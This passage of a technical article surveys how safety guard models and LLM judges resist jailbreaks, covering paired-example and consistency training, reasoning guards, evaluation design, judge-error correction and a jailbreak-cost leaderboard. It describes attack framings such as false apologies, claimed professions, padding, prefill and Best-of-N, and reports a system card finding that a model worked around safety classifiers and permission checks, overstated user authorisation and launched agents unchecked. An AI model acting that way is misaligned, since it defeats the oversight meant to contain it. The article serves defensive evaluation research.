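Anthropic chose to accept many such false alarms. It sets the threshold so that the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this extra blocking a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the threshold then gets answers only to these low-risk requests. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin larger than for any earlier model.

In July, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block. It includes clearly malicious work, such as writing ransomware, but also penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Since a classifier can't verify that permission, Anthropic is blocking such work for all users of Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. This keeps false claims of authority from misleading the classifiers, but it also blocks users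 whose claims are true.

Outside testers have examined some of these systems, but much of the public information about their tests comes from Anthropic. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute had also tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers before the company released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

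The UK institute's published conclusion about the whole industry is more cautious. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) says that every system the institute had tested by December 2025 could still be bypassed in some way. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026) reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5 has. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest level on its own draft scale. This doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks.

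The system card also describes how a model can get around a safety judge without a malicious user. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found rare cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task. In some of these cases, the model overstated what the user had authorised. These workarounds, together with cases in which the model started other agents without permission checks, made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored.

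## Training a judge to look past framing

Cascades, chunks and pooling rules change which text a judge reads or how it combines its scores, so they don't help much if the judge has learned that a professional tone means safety. Developers can address this in training by changing the examples, penalising inconsistent verdicts, teaching the judge to reason before giving a verdict, or supplying the policy as a question. But training can overcorrect and make the judge flag legitimate requests from doctors, security staff and researchers.

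### Paired examples

A claimed profession can become a shortcut, just as a refusal phrase can, if it helps predict the labels in the training data. Suppose a guard model's training set contains 2,000 requests:

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| States a professional purpose | 100 | 900 |
| States no purpose | 900 | 100 |

A guard could ignore the request itself, check only for a stated purpose, and still be right 90% of the time. If a and b are the counts in the top row and c and d those in the bottom row, the correlation between stating a purpose and being harmful is

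φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here φ is (10,000 − 810,000) / 1,000,000, or −0.8. To remove the correlation, the developer copies 800 of the harmful requests in the bottom row and adds a professional purpose to each copy. The developer then copies 800 of the harmless requests in the top row and deletes the purpose from each copy. Every cell now contains 900 requests, so φ is zero. The rule is now right only half the time, so the guard has to learn something else.

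Even with equal label totals, a guard can learn to associate a stated purpose with a label if the developer collects new requests instead of copying old ones. The purpose might still appear with harmless labels in medicine and with harmful ones in computer security. The two patterns would cancel out in the totals, but a guard could learn both. Matched pairs avoid this problem because each request appears with and without the purpose, whatever its topic.

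Adding only harmful examples creates the opposite shortcut. If the developer adds 8,000 harmful requests with professional purposes to the original set, the top row becomes 8,100 harmful and 900 harmless. A stated professional purpose then predicts harm 90% of the time, and a guard trained on these data may flag a nurse for mentioning her job. Developers therefore also need harmless texts that look harmful, with the same framings as the harmful ones.

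Balanced data still have a drawback. In real traffic, people who state a professional purpose may be more likely to have a legitimate one, so a guard that ignores the statement loses some useful information. But the statement is useful only until attackers copy it, which they can do by adding one sentence to a request.

Strict safeguards can affect many users. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that Claude Fable 5's safeguards sent 8% to 9% of tasks to a weaker model, according to The Decoder. Some users also reported that the safeguards flagged MRI scan analysis as bioterrorism. These reports don't show how much of the problem comes from discounting users' stated purposes, since the safeguards may also react to the topic.

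Pairs can also teach a guard when its answer should change. Mistral's Shieldstral answers a yes/no question about a text. To train it, the developers had a language model rewrite safe texts to violate one category of a policy but not a similar one, for example violence but not kidnapping. They paired each rewritten text with two questions, one about each category, so the correct answer was "yes" to one and "no" to the other. A guard that reacts only to the text's general tone would get one of the two wrong.

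*Shieldstral* reports how about 4.4 million training samples of this kind affected the guard on a validation set. The false positive rates below aren't in the paper but follow approximately from its accuracy, precision and recall figures:

| Version | Violations caught | Texts wrongly said to violate the category |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on public data only | 46.0% | About 8% |
| Trained on public data and generated pairs | 95.0% | About half |
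| Final merged version | 85.7% | About 13% |

The pairs made the guard catch twice as many violations but also made it output "yes" far too often. The developers corrected most of this by merging the weights of three models: the one trained with the pairs, the one trained without them, and a general chat model. The false positives are mostly harmful texts that belong to another category, so they don't measure how the guard's errors affect legitimate users. The pairs vary the question but keep the text the same, so they don't train the guard to ignore a claimed profession or an apology.

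### Consistency training

Paired examples need correct labels. Consistency training needs only two versions of a text that should get the same treatment, and it penalises the difference between them:

L = d(f(plain), f(wrapped))

Here f is whatever should stay the same, such as the model's answer or its internal states, and d measures the difference. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to chatbots from Google's Gemma and Gemini families, trying two losses.

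The first makes the outputs match. The researchers record the answer, y, that the model gives to the plain prompt before training. They then train the model to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt:

L_output = −Σ log p(y_t | wrapped prompt, y_1 … y_{t−1})

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer. A token the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one it gives a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3.

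The second makes the internal states match:

L_activation = mean of ‖h_{t,l}(wrapped) − h⁰_{t,l}(plain)‖²

Here h_{t,l} is the hidden state at token t and layer l, and h⁰ is the corresponding state in the frozen original model. The average covers all layers but only the tokens in the ending that both prompts share. Training became unstable when the researchers tried to match the states at every position.

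The jailbreak experiments used harmful requests wrapped in various ways, including role play and long lists of harmless requests. They included only cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. This filter is essential because without it, a model that answers the plain request would learn to answer the wrapped one too.

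The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The ClearHarm column covers plainly harmful requests that the researchers applied jailbreaks to, and the WildGuardTest column covers jailbreak attempts that people had labelled. The last two columns show how many harmless requests the model answered. The XSTest requests sound dangerous, and the WildJailbreak requests imitate the style of jailbreaks.

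| Training | Successful attacks, ClearHarm | Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Output consistency | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation consistency | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Preference training | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Imitation of an older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

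Preference training makes the model's answer to the plain prompt more likely and its answer to the wrapped prompt less likely. The last method uses refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of the model's own.

Output consistency stopped most attacks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. We would expect this from the four-cell table, because the training examples all came from harmful requests and the model never learned to answer harmless requests with the same framing. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such requests to the training data would reduce the needless refusals, but they left them out to compare the methods in isolation.

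The effect on harmless requests varies by model. On Gemma 3 27B, output consistency training lowered the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 76.4% to 11.0%. The model still answered 93.0% of XSTest requests, and its answer rate on WildJailbreak fell only from 97.1% to 89.4%. For Gemini, some training settings had a smaller effect on harmless requests but gave less protection.

These rates come from just 86 XSTest prompts and 105 WildJailbreak prompts, all selected because they look harmful, so the rates don't show how often the model would refuse ordinary users. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled which answers were refusals, and the researchers agreed with 79% of its labels on a deliberately difficult sample.

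Activation consistency had less effect on jailbreaks, although an earlier experiment had suggested that matching internal states could be powerful. In that experiment, on sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong), Irpan and colleagues replaced Gemma 2 2B's states on prompts containing a wrong suggestion with its states on plain prompts. This raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Training a model to produce matching states by itself is harder, and activation consistency reduced sycophancy only about as well as output consistency did.

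The two losses also change a model in different ways. When Gemma 3 4B learned to give matching answers, its internal states on plain and wrapped prompts moved further apart. If a guard model behaved the same way, it could give consistent verdicts without representing the two versions alike. Most operators care mainly about the verdicts, but an activation probe trained on the guard's internal states before this training might stop working.

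Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, extended the method to attention. For each head and each shared token, they penalise the difference between the attention weights on the plain prompt and those on the wrapped one:

L_attention = mean of JSD(A_plain, A_wrapped)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of weights are identical and grows as they become more different. This loss reduced sycophancy and jailbreaks on average across five open models. But methods that matched internal states, including attention, didn't work against attacks that supply the opening words of the answer. This is probably because these attacks leave the prompt unchanged, and later words in a causal model can't affect the prompt's states, so there was hardly any difference to penalise. Training on outputs reduced the success rate of these attacks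 to zero.

Matching internal states can even do harm. When users repeatedly rejected its answers, Gemma 3 27B sometimes produced text that resembled distress. Output consistency almost eliminated this text, while all three methods based on internal states made it more common.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a "student", which is given a jailbreak, to behave like a "teacher", which is given the direct request. Its jailbreak training set consists of 100 harmful prompts and their jailbroken variants, so it also lacks harmless requests with the same framing.

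### Consistency training for guard models

Chatbots and judges have different tasks, so a chatbot's success at ignoring a wrapper doesn't show that a guard model can learn to do the same. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained guards directly. They had a small language model paraphrase answers, kept the paraphrases that the same model judged to have the original meaning, and penalised differences in the guard's scores:

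L = (1/n) Σ |p_i − p̂|

Here p_i is the probability the guard assigns to paraphrase i being safe, and p̂ is the target for all n paraphrases. The method doesn't use labels, so the target has to come from the guard's own scores.

Training a guard to score every version of an answer at the average of its scores for all versions can make it consistently wrong. Suppose five versions of a harmful answer get safety scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. The guard correctly flags the first three, but the average is 0.55, so training towards it would make the guard pass all five. In the experiments, training towards the average raised scores and made verdicts more stable, but reduced accuracy on BeaverTails, a labelled test set.

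Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target based on the shape of the distribution. They convert the scores to logits and check whether the high or the low scores form the longer tail. If a few versions look much safer than the rest, as in the example, the target is the 25th percentile, or 0.30. If a few look much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. If the distribution is roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th.

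This rule would fix the example, but it would fail if the guard missed most versions of a harmful answer. The few correct low scores would then form the tail, and training would raise them towards the incorrect majority. The method makes a guard's usual verdict more stable, so it works only when that verdict is right.

The flip rate below is the share of answers whose verdict changed for at least one paraphrase. The researchers calculated it separately for answers that the guard scored as clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe, then averaged the three rates.

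| Guard model | Flip rate before → after | Accuracy on BeaverTails before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

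All six guards became more consistent, and accuracy rose or stayed about the same. But averaging the three rates equally hides large differences between them. Before training, Llama Guard 3 8B changed its verdict on half of the clearly unsafe answers but on only 0.25% of the clearly safe ones.

The results were less encouraging when Pinneri and Louizos paraphrased answers in styles the guards hadn't seen in training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Llama Guard changed its verdict on fewer of the clearly unsafe answers (37.0%, down from 58.3%) but on more of the clearly safe ones (10.0%, up from 6.5%). Granite Guardian also changed its verdict on more of the clearly safe answers (26.9%, up from 18.9%), and its average rate over the three groups rose slightly. Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the improvements generalise to new styles, but these figures support that more for Llama Guard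 than for Granite Guardian. If the original verdicts were right, the extra changes on safe answers are new false alarms caused by style alone.

The study is still the most direct evidence that consistency training can work on guard models. But it only tests paraphrases, so it doesn't show whether the trained guards would resist padding, false apologies or claims of authority. The same loss could use those additions instead of paraphrases, as long as someone first checked that they didn't change how harmful the text was.

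### Guards that reason before they judge

A guard can also write out an analysis before giving its verdict. In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained such a guard from Qwen2.5 7B, a general language model. RSafe receives a list of prohibited categories, reasons step by step about whether the text falls under any of them, and then answers "safe" or "unsafe".

RSafe learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts and training favours the ones with higher rewards. The reward for each attempt is

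ρ = α · format + (1 − α) · accuracy

"Format" is 1 if the guard reasons first and then gives a verdict in the required form. "Accuracy" is 1 if the format is right and the verdict matches the label. Training compares each attempt's reward with the average reward across attempts at the same text. If α were 0.2, a correct attempt would get 1, a wrong one in the right format 0.2, and a badly formatted one 0. The average of these three is 0.4, so training would make the first attempt more likely and the other two less likely.

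This took only about 10,000 public examples, compared with Shieldstral's 54.1 million. But the reward depends only on the verdict, not the reasons for it, so a judge trained to reason can still learn a shortcut that the labels support. If refusals are nearly always labeled "harmless", as in WildGuardMix, an analysis that concludes "the answer refuses, so it is safe" earns the full reward.

Zheng and colleagues tested RSafe on prompts from WildGuardTest, which they had not used in training:

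| Guard model | F1, ordinary prompts | F1, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.5% | 31.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.2% | 60.9% |
| RSafe | 84.5% | 66.8% |
| RSafe, given the test's own categories | 89.9% | 71.7% |

RSafe did better than Llama Guard on adversarial prompts and slightly worse on ordinary ones. It still got 22% of the adversarial prompts wrong. Its advantage may not come from reasoning, since the two guards have different base models and training data, and this test doesn't include a version of RSafe without reasoning. The last row isn't a fair comparison with Llama Guard, because only RSafe received the test's categories.

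Zheng and colleagues did test RSafe with parts of the method removed on six other datasets. The result most relevant to legitimate users comes from responses to XSTest prompts. The accuracy and F1 figures there imply that RSafe wrongly flagged at most about 3% of harmless responses, compared with 22% to 25% for the version without reinforcement learning and 13% to 17% for the version without reasoning. RSafe needed both parts to keep false alarms low. Llama Guard 3 8B was still more accurate on this test, at 99.0% compared with RSafe's 97.0%.

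Cognitive-Driven Defense, from Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, tells the model more specifically what to look for. It trains the chatbot that answers requests, but a guard could follow the same procedure:

1. The model examines the whole prompt for odd phrasing, inconsistencies or an unusual structure.
2. If it finds any, it inspects the suspicious parts and names the manipulation, such as a replaced word or a translation.
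3. It uses this to work out what the prompt is really asking for.
4. It refuses if the underlying request is harmful and answers otherwise.

Let C(x) be the request that the model recovers from a prompt x. A judge that assesses only C(x) is unaffected by any change T to the prompt that leaves the recovered request the same, so that C(T(x)) = C(x). However, C may also remove relevant context. If a user wants help with a padlock on a neighbour's shed and the neighbour objects, the recovered request must include that objection.

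Pu and colleagues analysed 13 jailbreak techniques and found 21 basic manipulations, which they call meta-operations. They first trained models on written analyses that name these manipulations, using both jailbreaks and harmless prompts. They then used reinforcement learning, with one point for a correct result and another for a logically consistent analysis. A bonus encouraged the model to propose manipulations outside the 21. This bonus was larger when the model was less certain of its wording, up to a limit that kept it from outweighing the main reward.

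They tested Qwen2.5 7B on four newer kinds of jailbreak that the 21 manipulations don't cover. The jailbreaks' average success rate was 91.7% without a defence, 24.6% after training on the written analyses, and 14.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. With the bonus it was 4.2%, according to the paper's main results. The paper's breakdown by training stage shows lower numbers for this last step, but they exactly match the Llama model's results, so they probably don't belong to Qwen.

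The four attacks may not be entirely new to the model. How well it generalised depended on which attacks Pu and colleagues used for training, and they suggest that some of these were structurally similar to the unseen ones. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the result. SafeDecoding, which guides the choice of words without writing an analysis, held the same four attacks to a 9.8% success rate, while two other defences based on reasoning had rates of 29.1% and 47.9%.

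Training models to look for manipulation made them refuse fewer harmless requests. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, refusals fell from 15.1% to 8.2% for Qwen and from 11.9% to 6.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. The harmless prompts in the training data may have helped. Both models' win rates on AlpacaEval, which measures general helpfulness, fell by about one point.

Pu and colleagues report that the defence slows generation by a factor of 1.12 to 1.18. Their measure, the average token generation time ratio, compares the time per token, as its name suggests, so it would leave out most of the time a long analysis adds, which comes from writing more tokens. A guard that reasons spends this extra time on every text it screens, whereas Shieldstral produces a single token.

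The evidence on whether misdirection can corrupt the reasoning itself is mixed. Reasoning before giving a verdict didn't protect GuardReasoner from added refusals, and it tended to make the LLM judge that Hwang and colleagues tested easier to persuade. But gpt-oss-safeguard-20b also reasons first, and the additions that Zhou and colleagues tested hardly changed its verdicts. Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on how the model has learned to treat reassuring or persuasive text.

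### Supplying the policy as a question

Many guards learn a fixed list of prohibited categories, so a developer has to retrain them when the rules change. Shieldstral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard accept the policy at run time, Shieldstral as a yes/no question and gpt-oss-safeguard as written rules that it reasons about.

To prepare Shieldstral for different operators, its developers converted public datasets into questions and varied the wording and the format of the conversations. They also varied the strictness by source, instructing the guard to flag borderline cases in jailbreak data but only clear harm in data on response quality. This should make the guard less sensitive to how an operator phrases the policy, which is a different skill from ignoring how a user phrases a request.

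Both guards have an average F1 of 84.9% on the text benchmarks in *Shieldstral*, although gpt-oss-safeguard is nearly seven times larger. The paper doesn't report separate results for the adversarial prompts in these benchmarks, such as those in WildGuardTest, so a guard could reach the same average by doing well on ordinary texts and badly on wrapped ones.

A separate test measures how well the guards adapt to new policies. Mistral's researchers created 52 categories that don't match those in Shieldstral's training data one to one. For each category, a language model wrote one text that fits it and one that fits only a similar category, and the guard has to answer the same question about both. Shieldstral's F1 was 91.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard's was 94.1%.

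These figures don't measure resistance to misdirection, because the two texts in each pair contain different harms and so have different correct answers. A test of misdirection would keep the harm the same and change the framing. The researchers also left out jailbreaks and prompt injection because other benchmarks cover them. The results from Zhou and colleagues are better evidence about gpt-oss-safeguard, but *Shieldstral* doesn't include a comparable test of its own model.

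The closest it comes is a comparison of languages, since translating a request shouldn't change how harmful it is. On prompts, Shieldstral's F1 fell from 91.4% in English to 55.5% in Indonesian, while gpt-oss-safeguard's fell from 87.7% to 78.5%. But on responses, both scored higher in Indonesian than in English. The test sets may therefore differ in difficulty, so the gap on prompts could overstate the effect of translation.

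A policy written at run time lets an operator decide how the guard should treat unverified claims. The operator could have the guard check whether a text gives usable instructions for causing harm, whatever purpose the user states. Zhou and colleagues took a similar approach when they rewrote a grading prompt, which made GPT-4o mini much more robust in their tests. A hospital could use a narrower policy that allows detailed discussion of radiation doses, which might spare its medical physicists the false alarms that users of Fable 5 reported. The guard still can't tell whether a user works at the hospital, so the narrower policy is safest on a system that only verified staff can use.

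## Measuring whether a judge is robust

When a guard model allows a harmful request that has a professional framing, the framing may have misled the model, or the model might have missed the request however it was worded. Young's results don't show which explanation is right, because the framed prompts had no plain versions to compare them with. A good test has to distinguish between them without rewarding a judge that flags everything.

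### Matched pairs and controls

The test should use matched pairs of the same harmful text with and without the added material, so that differences in difficulty between requests can't explain a change in the verdict. People who haven't seen the judge's verdicts should confirm that both versions are equally harmful under the policy in force. This is easy when the original words stay in place, but harder when a model has rewritten them.

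Suppose a judge catches 160 of 200 plain harmful texts and 150 of the same texts with an apology added. The apology turned 14 correct verdicts into misses, but it also turned 4 misses into correct verdicts. The flip rate is 14 / 160, or 8.75%, while the overall catch rate fell by only five points, from 80% to 75%. McNemar's test, which Young used to compare guards on the same prompts, considers only the texts on which the verdicts differ:

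χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction, so χ² is 10² / 18, or about 5.6. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If the plain and apologetic texts had been two unrelated sets of 200 requests, a difference between 80% and 75% could easily have been due to chance.

Testers also need to insert control text of similar length in the same place, to measure how many verdicts any addition would change. They need to run the judge repeatedly on the unchanged texts as well, to measure how many verdicts change by chance. For five of the nine guards that Feng and colleagues tested, the control sentences caused more than half as many failures as the inserted refusals did.

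The test also needs harmless texts with the same additions. Without them, a judge could score well by treating every apology or job title as a sign of harm. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of chatbots, pairs each of more than 1,010 adversarial prompts with a harmless one and reports separate scores for harmful answers and needless refusals. The same design would work for judges.

### Fixing the threshold first

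A flip rate is hard to interpret without the judge's false positive rate. Suppose padding lowers a harmful text's score from 0.70 to 0.45. The verdict flips if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.4, although the judge is equally sensitive to padding in both cases. The lower threshold makes the judge look more robust, but it probably also produces more false positives.

Testers should therefore choose the false positive rate first and set the threshold on a separate collection of harmless texts. For a rate of 1%, they pick the score that only 1% of those texts exceed. They then keep the threshold fixed, because adjusting it after seeing the test results would fit it to the test texts. An LLM judge that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" has no threshold, so testers should report its false positive rate beside its flip rate.

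Measuring a low false positive rate requires many harmless texts. With 1,000 texts, a threshold set for a rate of 0.1% depends on the one or two highest scores. A judge that raises no false alarms on 300 texts could still have a true false positive rate of about 1%. The harmless texts should also resemble the traffic the judge will screen.

### Attackers who can adapt

A judge's results against a fixed set of attacks overstate its robustness. Developers can train the judge on those attacks or similar ones, and a real attacker can keep changing an attack until it works.

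A stronger test lets people or automated systems study the defence and revise their attempts. A report should state whether these testers could see verdicts, scores or the judge's internals, and how much time and how many attempts they had, because all of these affect the results. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and a 63% chance in 100.

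Adaptive testing doesn't replace matched pairs, because an attacker may change several things at once, including the harm itself. A successful attack therefore shows that the judge can fail, but not why. Testers can turn successful attacks into matched pairs to find which change affected the verdict.

### How a misled judge changes a safety score

Researchers often use an LLM judge to estimate how frequently a model gives harmful answers. Let θ be the true share of harmful answers, c the share of these that the judge catches, and f its false positive rate. The share it flags is

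p = cθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 + 45 = 135 answers, so the measured harm rate is 13.5%.

Now suppose the model starts each answer with an apology but gives just as much harmful information. If the apologies lower the judge's catch rate to 50%, the judge flags 50 + 45 = 95 answers, and the measured rate is 9.5%. The model is as harmful as before but looks about 30% safer. The new measured rate is also closer to the true rate of 10%, because the false alarms nearly cancel out the misses. A measured rate close to the true rate therefore doesn't show that the judge works well.

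The same error can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model gives harmful answers 15% of the time, but the judge catches only 50% of them because of their apologetic style. The second model's measured rate is 11.75%, lower than the first model's original 13.5%, so the more harmful model looks safer.

### Correcting the measured rate

If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

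θ = (p − f) / (c − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the same equation for p. In the example, (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) gives the correct 10%.

The correction requires error rates measured on the same kind of text that the judge is scoring. If researchers apply the original catch rate of 90% to the apologetic answers, they get (0.095 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 5.3%, which is further from the true rate of 10% than the uncorrected 9.5%. With the true catch rate of 50%, they get 0.045 / 0.45, or 10%.

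People have to label a sample of answers to measure the error rates, which adds uncertainty. If they find 100 harmful answers with apologies and the judge catches 50, its true catch rate could plausibly be between 40% and 60%. The corrected harm rate would then be between 8.2% and 12.9%, even if the other figures were exact. When only a tenth of answers are harmful, people have to label about 1,000 randomly chosen answers to find 100 harmful ones.

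*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when researchers measure a judge's errors on one model's answers and use them to correct its scores for another model. The correction formula divides by c − f, a standard measure of a test's quality called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A small J therefore magnifies every other error.

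In one case study, the judge Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions as correct or incorrect. Its J was 0.382 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.094 on those from Gemma 3 12B, where the 95% interval included zero. At a J of 0.094, a one-percentage-point error in the measured rate becomes an error of more than ten points in the corrected rate. In another comparison in the case study, using the same error rates for both models made the better one look worse, and the interval excluded the true answer. The same arithmetic applies to verdicts on harm, though these questions weren't about safety.

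Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. If the values clearly differ, sharing isn't justified. If the interval for the difference includes zero, sharing may still be wrong, because a small sample can hide a real difference.

Another method, PPI++, starts from human labels on a sample of the model's own answers:

θ = h + λ(p_all − p_sample)

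Here h is the harm rate people found in the sample, p_sample is the judge's rate for the same sample, and p_all is the judge's rate for the remaining answers. λ sets the weight of the judge's verdicts. If people found 10% in the sample and the judge found 9% there and 9.5% elsewhere, a λ of 0.5 gives an estimate of 10.25%. When the judge is poor, λ can be close to zero, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In Fiedler's simulations, this method performed much better than the shared correction, but it needs new labels for every model.

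### When errors exaggerate harm

Judge errors can also make attacks on a model look more successful than they are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of four safety judges, including LlamaGuard 3, with 6,642 human labels of answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. The judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the type of harm, and was often close to the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced set.

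Some of the attacks select for answers that the judge wrongly flags as harmful. One of them, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the answer that the judge rates as most harmful. Even if the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, a search through 10,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors. The attack then counts as a success although the model gave no harmful answer.

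The near-chance accuracy doesn't apply to all model answers, because people labelled only those that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge. It also means that the study can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers as harmful, or about 22%. (The paper's text attaches this percentage to the harmless answers by mistake.)

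The paper corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In the earlier example, 90 of the 135 flags were right, so the corrected rate is 13.5% × 90/135, or 9%. With the misled judge, it is 9.5% × 50/95, or 5%. The correction removes false alarms but not misses, so it would make the effect of misdirection look larger.

The researchers also released two datasets, ReliableBench and JudgeStressTest. ReliableBench contains requests on which judges are more consistent, which should make comparisons between attacks less noisy. But its requests were chosen because they are easy to judge, so it can't measure how a judge handles difficult cases. JudgeStressTest is meant for that.

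### Public test sets can mislead

A guard may do well on a public test set because of contamination, meaning that its training data included the test prompts or close copies of them. Young looked for signs of this in November 2025 by comparing guards' accuracy on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones.

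The two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, because about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that rarely flags anything gets most harmless prompts right, so its accuracy would fall on the new set even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts. Young's totals for harmful and harmless prompts let us estimate the catch rates separately, but only as ranges, because Young doesn't report how many of the ten new harmless prompts each guard got right.

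| Guard model | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful prompts correctly flagged, public | Harmful prompts correctly flagged, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts. But LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so its apparent 26-point decline comes from the different mix of prompts. Young's conclusion that all the guards did substantially worse on new attacks therefore doesn't hold for LlamaGuard-3-8B.

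Contamination could explain the declines that remain, but so could the business and research framings in many of the new prompts. There are also only 145 new prompts, so the margin of error is about eight points. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination. A more direct test would use new prompts in the same blunt style as the public ones, so that framing couldn't explain a fall in the catch rate.

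Public prompts can also be too easy to recognise. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, February 2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, and found that both rely heavily on words and phrases that make the bad intent obvious. Real attackers have good reason to avoid such wording. A judge could learn to react to this vocabulary and score highly without recognising the same harm in plainer language, so the test would hide the shortcut.

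Many of AdvBench's 520 prompts are also nearly the same. More than 45% had a near-duplicate at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% were almost exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. Short prompts on related subjects are naturally somewhat similar, so maths problems are an imperfect comparison. But if a judge flags one prompt, it will probably flag the near-copies too. The test then provides less evidence than 520 independent prompts would, so a margin of error that assumes independence is too narrow.

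Both researchers work at Labelbox, a data-labelling company that could benefit from demand for better datasets. This doesn't affect the duplicate counts, which anyone can check because the datasets are public.

### The cost of defeating a model's safeguards

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat a model's safeguards. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They tried these on requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

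Attacks were tested in three stages because testing every attack on every request would have been too expensive. An attack had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a given field to reach the second stage, and on half of 24 others to reach the third. An attack that then worked on at least 75% of all 72 requests in that field counted as a universal jailbreak. The price of a universal jailbreak is the expected cost of finding one by random search, based on the cost of each query and how often attacks succeed, and adjusted for jailbreaks that are only slight variations of each other.

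| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

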